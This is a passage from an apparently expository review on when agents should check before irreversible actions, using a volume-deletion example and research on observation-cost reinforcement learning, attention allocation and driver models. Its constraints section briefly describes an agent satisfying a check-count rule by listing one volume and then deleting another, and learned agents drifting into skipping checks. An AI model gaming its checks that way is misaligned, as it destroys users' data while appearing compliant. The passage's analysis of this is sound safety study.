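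Usually only some of the misses have a common cause. Let b be the share of hazards that the listing can never show. However many clear reports the agent gets, the odds of a hazard can't fall below b times their starting value. The agent should delete only if the odds are below G/L, or 1 to 100, and at 14:10 they are about 10.5 to 100. So if b is more than about 9.5%, no number of listings can justify the deletion. The agent would need a check that fails for different reasons, such as asking each machine which volumes it has attached. Repeating the listing also doesn't help if the service stores its answer for five minutes and returns the same copy to every request, since six replies would contain only one observation.

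### Keeping watch for the right moment

If the agent knows that vol-7 is in use and wants to delete it as soon as it becomes free, it has to decide how often to check. Matthew and colleagues calculated the best plan for this kind of problem. In their standard version, a signal has a 2.4% chance of starting at each step and lasts 25 steps on average. The agent gains a net 15 points for reporting the signal correctly and loses 5 for a false report. It also loses points for the attention that makes its readings reliable.

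The best plans have the same three parts as the rule for vol-7. The agent waits when a signal is improbable, looks when it is fairly probable, and acts without looking when it is almost certain. If the penalty for attention rises in proportion to the amount of attention, the agent makes occasional, very accurate checks. Each check that finds nothing lowers the agent's belief that there is a signal to nearly zero, and the belief then takes the same time to climb back to the level at which looking is worthwhile. The best plan is therefore to check at regular intervals, which are shorter when success is worth more or when signals are briefer or more frequent.

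Regular checks stop being the best strategy if the cost of attention rises steeply enough. The change is abrupt and happens when cost grows as roughly the 1.7th power of attention. Above that exponent, the agent does better with low-attention glances, looking more closely only after a glance suggests a signal.

Timing matters a great deal in this model. Matthew and colleagues compared each plan with one that spread the same average attention evenly over time. About 12% of the even plans lost points overall, and the rest earned a median of 46% of what the best plan earned. But the agent in these calculations knows every rate and reward exactly. The section "How reinforcement learning agents learn when to look" covers the harder problem of an agent that has to learn them from experience.

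### When the numbers are unknown

An agent seldom knows r. If its estimate is ten times too low, it will think it can delete without another check for 60 seconds, when the true limit is 6. Deleting at 60 seconds saves a $1 check but carries an expected loss of about $10. If the estimate is too high, the agent wastes at most $1 on each unnecessary check. So it makes sense to assume a high rate when deciding whether to skip a check.

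Showing that a rate is low takes a lot of observation. If no hazard arises in n minutes of observation, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per minute. To delete without re-checking one minute after looking, the agent needs r to be below 0.001 per minute, and establishing that would take 50 hours of observation with no hazards. If L were $1 million, the observation would take almost six years.

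The agent may instead average over the rates it thinks possible. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, which still averages 0.01. The 6-second limit stays the same, but the age at which the agent should stop checking rises from 230 minutes to about 27 hours. After several hours, a quickly changing volume is almost certainly in use, but a slowly changing one may well be free, and a check will show whether the volume is free.

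*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* considers a similar problem for a physician who is unsure how probable the disease is. Ambiguity aversion means giving extra weight to the less favourable possibilities. A storage agent that took this to the limit would consider only the higher rate. It would start checking after about 3 seconds and give up on the volume after about two hours. It would be safer than the agent that averages, but it would abandon many volumes that a single check would have shown to be free.

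Estimating L is also difficult. The rule above treats it as fixed, but a database server writes more records the longer it runs. *The threshold model revisited* examines a similar problem in medicine, in which the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes aren't independent. If the loss grows by $250 for each minute the server has been writing, the agent can delete unchecked for about 54 seconds instead of 6, because any server it destroys in that time will have written very little. By ten minutes, though, the expected loss is $121, compared with $95 with a fixed L.

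People who agree on the probabilities may also weigh the losses differently. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, calculations put the threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis at around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors count a death caused by needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Whoever sets L for a software agent must similarly weigh deleting something valuable against failing to delete something useless.

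If L has no limit and the check has any miss rate above zero, the agent should never delete anything that might be in use. With a perfect check, the agent should still never delete unchecked, but the choice between checking and leaving the volume alone doesn't depend on L. One reply to the problem of unlimited loss is that real losses have a ceiling, even if it is the value of the whole company. At L = $1 million, a single check at 14:10 would need a miss rate below about 1 in 12,000. Three independent looks that each miss 1% would be good enough in theory, but even a rare error shared by all three would then account for most of the remaining risk. Reducing L with a backup is usually more practical than trying to prove that the looks are independent.

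Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Suppose there is a further probability u that deleting vol-7 would cause a $1,000 loss for a reason the listing can't detect. If u is more than about 0.9%, the agent should leave the volume alone even if the listing at 14:10 is perfect. Looking again doesn't reduce u. The company could estimate u from past deletions that followed a clear report, but it would need about 340 in a row without harm to be 95% confident that u was low enough. Those deletions would also have to resemble this one and be old enough for somebody to have noticed any damage.

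Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The most cautious is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Deleting the volume without checking could lose $1,000 and checking first could lose $1, while leaving the volume alone loses nothing, so an agent that followed this rule would never delete anything.

A less extreme rule uses regret, the difference between what an agent gets and what it could have got had it known the facts. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* applies regret to medical decisions, partly because people's choices often violate expected utility theory. For vol-7, the largest regret is $1,000 for deleting without checking, $10 for leaving the volume alone and $1 for a perfect check. An agent that minimises its largest regret would check, and it wouldn't need to know p or r.

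But that advice depends on how good the check is. If the listing misses a share m of hazards, the average regret from using it when the volume is in use is mL + c, which exceeds $10 once m is above 0.9%. The agent should then leave the volume alone even one second after a clear listing, even though the chance of a hazard is only about 1 in 6,000 at that point. An agent that ignores probabilities can't take account of how recently it looked. It can also only compare regrets for hazards somebody has thought to include.

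## How reinforcement learning agents learn when to look

The rule for when a check is worthwhile requires a hazard rate, a loss and the reliability of the check. A reinforcement learning agent starts without these values and has to learn them, or learn a policy that works without them, from the rewards that follow its actions. Researchers have mostly studied this by penalizing the agent for each observation.

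### Observing as an action with a price

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets an observation after every action without penalty. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, analysed a setting in which each observation reduces the agent's reward. They call it an action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process, or ACNO-MDP. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Action-contingent" means that the agent sees the state only if it chooses to, and "noiselessly observable" means that the observation is complete and correct.

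At each step the agent picks a pair ⟨a, m⟩. The control action a affects the environment, and m is 1 if the agent measures the state and 0 if it doesn't. A measurement costs c, so the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ) − c·mₜ]

Here R is the reward for the task, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025) credits Hansen with an approximate planning method for the problem in 1994, before the problem had its current name. Planning means working out a policy from known probabilities, which a learning agent has to discover.

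The timing of a measurement matters for irreversible actions. In *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023), a measurement shows the state after the action. If the storage agent pairs a measurement with the deletion of vol-7, it learns only whether it has just destroyed something. To protect the records, it has to pair the measurement with an earlier action, such as waiting. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) puts the measurement before the control action in every step. It also allows measuring to change the environment, as it would if frequent listings used up the company's request quota.

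### Replacing measurements with predictions

An early learning method came from Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*. It extends Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each state. Their agent, AMRL-Q, has two entries for every action, one with a measurement and one without. After each step it adjusts an entry as follows:

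Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) ← Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) + α [r − c·m + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the agent measured, s′ is the true next state, and the agent adds it to a count of which states follow which. If it didn't measure, it draws s′ from those counts and treats the draw as the true state. The estimates for actions with a measurement start slightly higher, so the agent measures often at first.

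Bellinger's team tried AMRL-Q on four small simulated problems, including a chain of states, a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and a taxi that collects and delivers passengers. On the chain, the agent replaced all its measurements with predictions in fewer than 30 episodes. On the lake, ordinary Q-learning, which measures at every step, took 14.0 steps per episode, while AMRL-Q took 18.5 steps but made only 10.5 measurements. In the taxi problem, AMRL-Q made 12.1 measurements per episode, compared with 14.8 for Q-learning.

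The chain and the lake were deterministic in these tests, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. Once an agent has learned such an environment, it learns nothing new by looking. When the ice was slippery, Bellinger and colleagues had to start the measuring entries at 10, a thousand times the value they used for the random version of the chain, to keep the agent looking long enough to learn. Even then, it began to measure less after about 1,000 episodes.

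According to Krale and colleagues, the drift occurs because each step updates both entries for an action with the same reward and next state, except that c is subtracted from the reward for the measuring entry. That entry therefore ends up lower, and the trained agent never measures except when it explores at random. The underlying problem is that the table has rows for "vol-7 is free" and "vol-7 is in use" but none for "vol-7 is probably free". An agent that always assumes the most likely next state would predict at 14:01 that the volume was still free, base the same prediction for 14:02 on that one, and still be certain at 14:10.

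### Choosing the action first, then the measurement

An agent can avoid this error by keeping a belief. Nam's team tried two ways to do this. In one, the agent measures at every step until it has a model of the environment, then passes the model to a general-purpose planner for partially observable problems. In the other, it plans from the start and corrects its model whenever it measures. Krale and colleagues report that both did better than the general learning method Nam's team compared them with, and that measuring first did slightly better than planning from the start. But general-purpose planners need a lot of computation, which restricts them to small environments.

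Act-then-measure reduces the computation by splitting the decision. The agent first chooses a control action as if all its uncertainty would disappear after that action. It then calculates what a measurement would be worth:

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s) [max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, ã)]

Here b′ is the belief the agent will hold after action a, and ã is the action it would take next without measuring. The term in brackets is the gain from knowing that the state is s. The agent measures if MV is zero or more. In the paper's example, the best action earns a reward of 0.8 on average without a measurement and 1 with one, so measuring is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by no more than 0.2. If the storage agent waits at 14:10 and must then either delete vol-7 or leave it alone permanently, the formula gives $8.05, as the earlier calculation did.

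An agent that ignores future uncertainty may choose an action that would be best if it always knew where it was, but that leads to a part of the environment where it has to measure at every step. Krale's team prove that the total loss can't exceed Σₜ γᵗc, the discounted sum of the penalty c for measuring at every step, and they construct a case in which the loss is that large. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 20.

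Their learning algorithm, Dyna-ATMQ, did better than both AMRL-Q and the measure-first method in two kinds of test environment, and could handle much larger environments than the measure-first method. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. If a learned model assigns zero probability to vol-7 being in use, every state with positive probability calls for the same action, so the sum is zero and the measurement appears to be worth −c. The agent then never measures, so it never finds out that the model is wrong.

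### Choosing how long to go without looking

An agent can also decide in advance when to look next. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called DMSOA with two neural networks, one that picks an action and another that picks how many times to repeat it. The agent sees the state only after the last repeat. They compared it with OSMBOA, an earlier agent that decides at every step whether to look and otherwise uses the last measurement it remembers.

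The table shows the share of steps on which each trained agent took a measurement, calculated from the ratios that Bellinger and colleagues report.

| Task | DMSOA | OSMBOA |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 44% | 73% |
| Swinging a two-part arm above a line | 69% | 49% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 39% | 75% |

DMSOA also performed the tasks better, even where it took fewer measurements. It kept the pole up for longer, raised the arm sooner and landed successfully more often. OSMBOA tended to stop measuring altogether once it seemed to be on course. This saved many measurements when it was right, but a wrong judgement in the video game Pong generally lost it the match. In the landing task, both agents took few or no measurements just before touchdown, when a mistake would be final, so they had not learned to look more often as the irreversible moment approached. This is not necessarily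 an error, since a steady craft close to the ground may have nothing left to correct.

Most earlier work gave the agent its task reward even when it hadn't looked. Bellinger's team argue that an agent can't know its reward without looking, so theirs receives a fixed bonus for each step without a look, which encourages it to look less often. On the cart, a step earned 1.1 points without a look and 1 point with one. In the landing task, OSMBOA landed successfully less often than DMSOA but got a slightly higher total reward because its flights lasted longer.

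Most physical systems change continuously. In *When to Sense and Control?*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) let the agent choose an action and how long to apply it, then observe the system again when that time ends. The objective in their framework, Time-adaptive Control and Sensing (TaCoS), is the total reward over the whole period minus a penalty for each interaction. A standard learning algorithm can solve the problem if the duration is treated as part of the action and the time remaining as part of the state.

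In one test, the agent had to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. A penalty of 0.1 per interaction reduced the number of interactions from 200 to 24. The agent pushed for long stretches on the way up and adjusted often at the top, where small errors grow quickly. It could still do the task when limited to five interactions. In general, the agent looked more often when the environment was more random. When Treven and colleagues fixed the total number of interactions, agents that chose their own timing did better than agents with evenly spaced interactions, especially when the number was small.

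Treven's team also give a version that learns a model of the environment, and prove that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. One of these is that the system changes smoothly, with small random disturbances acting on it continuously. A pendulum in a breeze meets this condition, but a server that attaches vol-7 at 14:06 doesn't, because the state jumps from free to in use without warning.

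Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, combined TaCoS with COMBRL, an algorithm that gives the agent extra reward for visiting states its model predicts poorly. The combination got at least as much reward as a version with a fixed control rate and used fewer interactions. According to their theory, though, the agent must take more measurements per episode as training goes on to approach the best policy in continuous time, because any fixed number leaves stretches in which its model can stay wrong.

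### Observations that come with some actions

Often an agent can't observe the state on demand. Some actions happen to reveal it, some don't, and some do so only part of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) assigns each action a probability β(a) of showing the agent the resulting state. The ACNO-MDP is a special case in which every control action has a version with β = 0 and a lower-reward version with β = 1.

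They first prove that an optimal policy exists and that it needs to remember only the last observed state and the actions taken since. An agent that knows the environment's probabilities can calculate its belief about the current state from these. In the vol-7 example, the agent would need to remember only that vol-7 was free at 14:00 and that it has done ten minutes of other work since. The agent can therefore choose a whole sequence of actions at each observation and carry it out until the next observation.

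Their second main result concerns learning. Regret is the total reward an agent loses, over all its episodes, compared with the best policy. After K episodes the regret of their algorithm grows no faster than

√(K d³ / (1 − γ)³)

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a state and an action. The average loss per episode therefore falls as 1/√K, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many episodes. The rate matches the known one for agents that see everything. But the comparison is with the best policy that has the same limited observations, which may itself be poor.

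The proof needs strong assumptions. The environment's probabilities must be linear in the features, and the agent must already have an accurate estimate of how sequences of actions play out and be able to find the best of infinitely many sequences. In the simulations, Ryabchenko and Mou gave the agent the exact features and a list of 1,012 sequences to choose from, in two six-state environments. In one, where the best policy is always to swim upstream, agents that observed less often learned faster because they stuck to a course for longer. In the other, a current pulled the agent away from the rewards in the middle, and agents that observed more often did better because they could correct their position.

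### Robots that act in chunks

Many learned robot policies similarly use one camera image to produce a chunk, a sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it uses another image. If a chunk has 50 movements and the robot makes 50 per second, the last movement relies on an image about a second old, plus the time the policy took to compute the chunk. If the robot carried out only the first ten movements before using a new image, that age would fall to about a fifth of a second, plus computing time, but the policy would have to compute five times as many chunks.

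A simple calculation shows what the best length depends on. Suppose each look costs c, disruptive changes arise at a rate r, and after a change the robot loses D per second until it looks again. For chunks of length T that are short compared with the time between changes, the average cost per second is about

c/T + rDT/2

The average loss per second is lowest when the time between looks is T = √(2c/(rD)), where c is the number of points lost per look, r is the average number of changes per second, and D is the number of points lost per second of acting on an outdated image. If c is 1, D is 25 and changes come once every 50 seconds on average, the best interval is two seconds. If changes become four times as frequent, it falls to one second. The two swimming environments fit this pattern, since long commitments reduce reward only in the one where the agent has to keep correcting, not in the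 one where the best action never changes.

The formula averages over the whole chunk, so irreversible actions need different treatment. In a two-second chunk, the image used for a cut or weld is fresh if the movement comes at the start but two seconds old if it comes at the end. A robot can still use long chunks if it ends the current one just before any irreversible movement and takes a new image.

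Software agents produce chunks too. Suppose the storage agent lists the volumes once and writes a script that deletes ten of them, one a minute. The first deletion relies on a fresh listing. At the hazard rate used earlier, 1% a minute, the tenth has an 8.6% chance of deleting a volume that a machine has attached since the listing. The script needs to list the volumes again before each deletion.

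### Why rare disasters teach checking badly

All these methods learn from the rewards the agent happens to receive, so they work poorly when the event that makes checking worthwhile is rare. Suppose an unchecked act ends in disaster with probability p = 0.002, a disaster loses the agent L = 1,000 points, and a perfect check deducts c = 1 point. Acting unchecked loses 2 points on average and checking loses 1, so checking saves an average of 1 point per act.

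The agent will have great difficulty detecting this 1-point gain. An unchecked act loses 1,000 points with probability 0.002 and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation of the loss is 1,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998), or about 45. After n unchecked acts, the standard error of the average loss is 45/√n. The agent needs about 8,000 unchecked acts before the gain equals two standard errors, and by then it will have caused 16 disasters on average.

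Before that, many agents will have learned the wrong lesson, that skipping the check is better. The chance of no disaster in 500 unchecked acts is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. Agents that avoid disaster this way save 500 points and see no harm from skipping. They have learned correctly from their rewards, all of which favoured skipping.

After a disaster, an agent that gives most weight to recent experience can still return to skipping checks. For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 might value checking at −1 and have come to value skipping at 0. One disaster lowers the value of skipping to −100. Each safe unchecked act then moves that value a tenth of the way back to 0, and after 44 of them the agent again values skipping above checking. If the agent chooses at random one time in ten, and half of those choices are unchecked, this takes about 900 acts in total. It then skips checks for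 another 500 acts or so, until the next disaster. Even after many such cycles, the agent skips checks more than a third of the time. With a learning rate of 0.001 it forgets more slowly, but its estimate of the value of skipping still varies by about 1 point, as much as the difference it needs to detect.

The experiments described above don't test this, because their penalties for failure are no larger than their rewards for success. The landing task subtracts 100 points for a crash and adds 100 for a landing, and falling through the ice ends the episode with no reward. The regret bound offers little help, because it assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a disaster lowers the reward by 1 on that scale, a check lowers it by 0.001, and wrongly skipping the check lowers it by 0.001 on average. A bound that falls as 1/√K rules out an average loss that small only after a million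 episodes, even if every other factor in the bound equals 1. And if nobody notices for a month that the customer records are gone, the agent that deleted them may never receive the penalty.

### Making rare hazards easier to learn from

A simulator can make hazards common. If a hazard comes up in 20% of simulated acts instead of 0.2%, the designer can correct for this by making each disaster lose 10 points instead of 1,000. The average loss is still 2 points per act, but the standard deviation falls from 45 to 4. The agent then needs about 64 unchecked acts to detect the gain from checking, instead of 8,000, and its mistakes harm no one. Without the correction, it would learn to give up as many as 200 points for a check that is worth 2 at the real hazard rate.

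These figures are calculated on the assumption that simulated hazards look like real ones. Shaik and Venkataraman's simulated robots, described earlier, only partly support that assumption, since the visual detectors did not transfer to very different tasks. A storage agent trained on simulated database servers might likewise miss a volume that the finance department needs.

The agent can also learn about hazards from its own checks, since each one shows whether a hazard was present. Over 8,000 checked acts, it would find about 16 hazards without a disaster. An agent with an explicit model of the hazard rate can use this information directly.

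Such an agent should start with a pessimistic model, which assumes the highest hazard rate consistent with its observations. By the 3/n estimate given earlier, that rate is 0.6% after 500 observations without a hazard. The expected loss from not checking is then 6 points, so the agent keeps checking, at 1 point per check. It would stop only after 3,000 observations in a row without a hazard. If the true rate is 0.2%, the chance that the first 3,000 observations include no hazard is about 0.25%, compared with 37% for the first 500. If there is no hazard, the agent wastes 3,000 points on checks, as many as it would lose in three disasters.

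Treven and colleagues do the reverse in the version of TaCoS that learns a model. Their agent plans with the most favourable model that its data allow, which leads it to explore and learn quickly. That makes sense with a simulated pendulum, but an agent that took this approach with vol-7 would assume the lowest plausible hazard rate and delete the volume to learn from the result.

The high starting values in AMRL-Q work roughly like pessimism, since they make the agent look until it learns from experience to stop. On the random version of the chain, Bellinger and colleagues found that too low a starting value made the agent rely on its predictions too early, so it needed more steps and, in the end, more measurements. Larger values gave more consistent results between runs. But the effect fades with experience, even if the agent has not yet met the rare event.

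Designers can also constrain how often something harmful may happen. During training, the algorithm raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. A limit on disasters has the same weakness as before, because a batch of 500 unchecked acts will show no disaster 37% of the time, and the penalty will then fall. A limit on deletions without a recent check works better, because all 500 acts count against it and the agent gets the signal at once. The reversibility penalty that Grinsztajn and colleagues used in Sokoban also acts on each risky push, without waiting for the puzzle to become unsolvable. However, the agent learns to satisfy whatever the designer counts. If any listing counts as a check, the easiest way to comply may be to list vol-6 and then delete vol-7.

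## Dividing attention among several things to watch

In the methods covered so far, the agent had one environment to look at, and each look reduced its reward by a set amount. An agent that watches several things also has to consider that while it looks at one of them, it can't look at the rest.

Engineers first studied this problem in people. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders examined how operators divide their glances among the dials on an instrument panel. He applied the sampling theorem of communications engineering, under which an observer needs about 2W samples per second to reconstruct a signal that contains no frequency above W cycles per second. An operator who wants to know every reading at all times should therefore look at each dial at a rate proportional to how fast it can change. Practised observers looked more often at the faster dials, but they looked at slow dials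 more than the theory required and at fast ones less. The theory leaves out the consequences of missing a change, which matter as much as speed when one dial shows reactor pressure and another shows room temperature.

### A rule for dividing looks

Suppose the storage agent supervises two jobs, one that copies customer records to a new server and one that compresses old logs. Each job goes wrong once every 100 minutes on average. Until the agent notices, a fault in the copying job destroys $400 worth of records a minute, and a fault in the compression job destroys $100 worth of logs a minute.

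If the agent looks at job i every Tᵢ minutes, a fault is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so on average it runs for Tᵢ/2 minutes. The expected damage per minute is then

wᵢTᵢ/2

where wᵢ is the fault rate times the damage per minute of fault. That makes w equal to 4 for the copying job and 1 for the log job. The formula holds only if the intervals are short compared with the time between faults.

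Each look takes ℓ minutes, and the agent can spend a share B of its time on looking, so the looks have to satisfy Σ ℓ/Tᵢ = B. In the best division, one more look must prevent the same amount of damage whichever job gets it, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving looks from one job to the other. A small increase in how often the agent looks at job i prevents wᵢTᵢ²/2 dollars of damage per extra look. Making this equal for all jobs means that Tᵢ is proportional to 1/√wᵢ, and the budget then fixes the intervals:

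Tᵢ = (ℓ/B) · (Σⱼ √wⱼ) / √wᵢ

If each look takes one minute and the agent has no other work, it should look at the copying job every 1.5 minutes and the log job every 3 minutes. The copying job is four times as dangerous but gets only twice as many looks, because each extra look at a job prevents less damage than the one before. The table compares this schedule with other ways to divide the same time.

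| Division of looks | Copying job | Log job | Expected damage per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | every 1.5 minutes | every 3 minutes | $4.50 |
| Equal | every 2 minutes | every 2 minutes | $5.00 |
| In proportion to w | every 1.25 minutes | every 5 minutes | $5.00 |
| Square-root rule reversed | every 3 minutes | every 1.5 minutes | $6.75 |

Looking at jobs in proportion to their danger does no better than looking at them all equally often, for any number of jobs and any weights. One-minute looks can't be exactly 1.5 minutes apart, so the agent could repeat the cycle "copying, copying, logs", which brings the damage to about $4.83.

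The number of jobs affects the damage more than how the agent divides its looks among them. With n equally dangerous jobs, the damage grows as n², because doubling the number of jobs also doubles how long each one waits for a look. Unreliable looks add to the damage too. If each look at one job independently has a 50% chance of missing a fault, faults there run three times as long on average, so the agent should treat that job as three times as dangerous and look at it about 1.7 times as often, relative to the others. By contrast, a high miss rate weakened the case for a single look before a deletion, and could make that look not worth taking.

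### What a second task costs

If another task takes half of the agent's time, B falls to one half. Both intervals double, to 3 and 6 minutes, and the expected damage doubles to $9 a minute. Each half-minute spent on the other task adds $4.50 of expected damage, so that task is worthwhile only if it earns more than $9 for each minute spent on it.

Sharing attention also gives every look a dollar cost, even if nobody charges for it. When the agent spends all its time on the two jobs, losing a little looking time adds damage at a rate of $4.50 per minute lost. When it has only half its time for them, the rate is $18 per minute, because the intervals between looks are already long and further delay does more harm.

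This affects checks before irreversible actions. The rule above is for damage that continues until somebody notices, whereas deleting vol-7 does all its harm at once, so the agent needs a look just before the deletion. At 14:10 a perfect check of vol-7 was worth $9.05 before subtracting its cost. Suppose that listing the volumes took a full minute and the agent had to take that minute from the two jobs. With all its time for looking, the agent could afford the check. With half, the minute would cost at least $18, and the agent should leave vol-7 alone. It should not conclude that it is too busy to check and delete the volume anyway, since the risk in deleting hasn't changed. (The section "How a second task affects checks by language-model agents" covers whether real agents hold back in this way.)

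### Sensing the most urgent need

The reversed rule in the table does worse than an equal division, so dividing attention unevenly helps only if the right things get more of it. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, found the same ordering in a simulation. Their agent searches a six-by-six grid for food and water, and dies if its level of either reaches zero. It can't read its levels of hunger, thirst and suffocation exactly. The agent divides a fixed budget, which determines how often the readings are correct, among those three channels and a fourth that carries no useful information.

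An agent that divides its attention evenly gets each reading right 65% of the time. At each step, the selective agent makes its reading of the need it believes is most urgent 90% likely to be correct, and the others about 57%. Across 11 layouts, the selective agent survived 41% of its 60-step trials, compared with 20% for the agent that divided its attention evenly. An agent that sharpened its reading of the least urgent need did worse than both. Even a planner that knew the environment's true rules survived only about 66%.

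About half of the benefit disappeared when the agent's planner didn't take into account which reading was sharper. On the easy layouts, where hunger was nearly always the main problem, an agent that always attended to hunger did as well as the selective one. When the researchers made the needs for food and water alternate, the selective agent outperformed it by 23.5 percentage points. Similarly, a fixed schedule is enough for the copying and log jobs as long as their weights stay at 4 and 1.

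### One strong look or several weak ones

So far each look has had a fixed quality. In the signal-detection model that Matthew and colleagues solved, the agent also chooses how much attention a to put into each reading, at a cost of

C(a) = c₁ · a^c₂

The scale c₁ is 0.2 in their standard version. The exponent c₂ sets how steeply the cost rises with attention. As described earlier, the best plan is to make regular, accurate checks when c₂ is below about 1.7, and to start with weak glances when it is above that.

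A rough calculation shows where such a limit comes from. A reading with attention a is correct with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so it multiplies or divides the odds of a signal by eᵃ. One strong reading at a = 3 changes the odds by a factor of 20 and is right 95% of the time. A weak reading at a = 1 changes them by a factor of 2.7 and is right 73% of the time. Starting from even odds, an agent can reach 95% certainty by repeating weak readings until it has three more of one answer than the other. This takes 5.9 readings on average if the signal doesn't change in the meantime.

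| Exponent c₂ | One strong reading | Weak readings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.18 |

The two methods incur the same penalty at an exponent of about 1.6. Matthew and colleagues' full solution also allows for lost time, for signals that start or stop between readings, and for changes in attention from one reading to the next, so the closeness to 1.7 is partly luck. But the change happens for the same reason in both calculations, which is that several low-attention readings incur a smaller total penalty than one high-attention reading when the penalty rises steeply with attention.

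Strong checks come at equal intervals because each one that finds nothing resets the agent's belief. Weaker checks come at irregular times, and the agent pays closer attention as evidence builds. A weak reading that finds nothing lowers the belief without resetting it. A reading that suggests a signal raises the belief and makes a closer look worthwhile, then a closer one still, until the agent is sure enough to act or a contrary reading lowers the belief again.

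Among the plans with regular checks, the frequency of checks was about twice as strongly associated with the reward for catching a signal as with the length of either the signal or the quiet period before it. A higher reward also made each check more thorough.

For software, Matthew and colleagues argue that doubling the computing effort often less than doubles the improvement in reliability. Each further improvement then takes steeply more computing, which favours starting with a check that takes little computing and escalating. That seems right for an inspection with several stages, such as looking at a volume's name, then its recent activity, then asking its owner. A listing that is quick and nearly always right is closer to the case where regular checks are best.

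All these plans come from exact calculation. In preliminary tests, agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, did not reliably find either pattern, so the right rewards do not guarantee that an agent will learn the best times to look. Matthew and colleagues suspect that errors in the networks' approximations caused the failures.

### When switching attention has its own cost

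Matthew and colleagues let attention rise and fall freely, but Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd (2022), in *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, penalize the agent more for starting to concentrate than for continuing. They built the model to interpret experiments on rodents that watch for a brief flash of light. They calculated the best policy by working backwards from the end of each trial, so the agent didn't have to learn it.

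A trial in the standard version has ten steps. In half of the trials, a signal turns on at some step from the fourth to the ninth, then has a 20% chance per step of turning off. At the tenth step, the agent says whether there was a signal and earns 1 point if it is right. Weak attention gives noisy readings but loses the agent no points. Strong attention halves the noise, but the agent loses 0.1 points for a step that switches into it and 0.014 for each step that maintains it.

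With these penalties, an agent that is already concentrating should keep concentrating through the first three steps, when it knows that no signal can appear. It loses 0.042 points by doing so, less than it would lose by letting go and incurring the 0.1 penalty again. If it were certain to need strong attention later, it should keep concentrating through as many as six idle steps. An agent that seems to be wasting effort on a quiet source may therefore be avoiding the penalty for coming back to it.

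An agent that starts with weak attention waits until around the fifth step to concentrate, because a signal is more likely to be on later in the trial, so it tends to miss early signals. Once it is sure it has seen a signal, it can relax, since nothing later changes the right answer. If it sees nothing, it can't be sure of the answer before the trial ends, so on average it concentrates more in trials without a signal.

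When Chebolu and colleagues reduced the share of trials with a signal to 15%, the agent concentrated much less often, and mainly after a hint of a signal. It also missed many more of the signals. This was still the best policy under the scoring, because correctly reporting no signal earned as many points as correctly reporting one. If missing a rare signal destroyed a company's records, the agent would need a reward that reflected the loss.

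### Learning when to look back at the road

Drivers divide their attention in a setting where mistakes can be fatal. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, modelled a driver who searches for an item on a dashboard screen. Their model has three parts, each of which learns by reinforcement:

- The driving agent steers and controls the speed. It loses a point for each tenth of a second off the road and also loses points for driving well above or below the speed limit.
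- The search agent moves its gaze from item to item on the screen. It loses points for the time this takes and gains some when it finishes.
- The supervisor decides which of the two gets the driver's eyes. Its reward is the sum of theirs, with driving counted five times.

While the driver looks at the screen, the driving agent estimates the car's position from its last view of the road and a simulation of the car's motion. The estimate drifts, and the agent tracks how uncertain it has become. During training, the agent had to drive blind for random periods of 0.2 to 5 seconds, so it learned that greater uncertainty tends to lead to lost points.

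The penalty for leaving the road comes too late to warn the supervisor, because the car has already left it. But the driving agent also learns a value, the total future reward it expects from its present situation, and this value falls as soon as the driver looks away. The supervisor receives both agents' values and whether the driver is looking at the road or the screen, and it learns from these when to switch the driver's gaze. Each switch takes 0.2 seconds, during which the driver sees neither the road nor the screen.

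The value falls faster at high speed, so the supervisor looks back sooner. In the allocation rule, higher speed raises w for the road and shortens the interval. The supervisor learned the effect of w from rewards, without ever being given w.

Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people in a driving simulator, in eight conditions that varied the speed, the number of items on the screen and the kind of search. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the model scored 0.89 for the average length of a glance at the screen and 0.93 for the time taken to finish a search, but only 0.53 for how far the car strayed from the middle of the lane. Some agreement was expected because they had adjusted the model's noise levels to these data.

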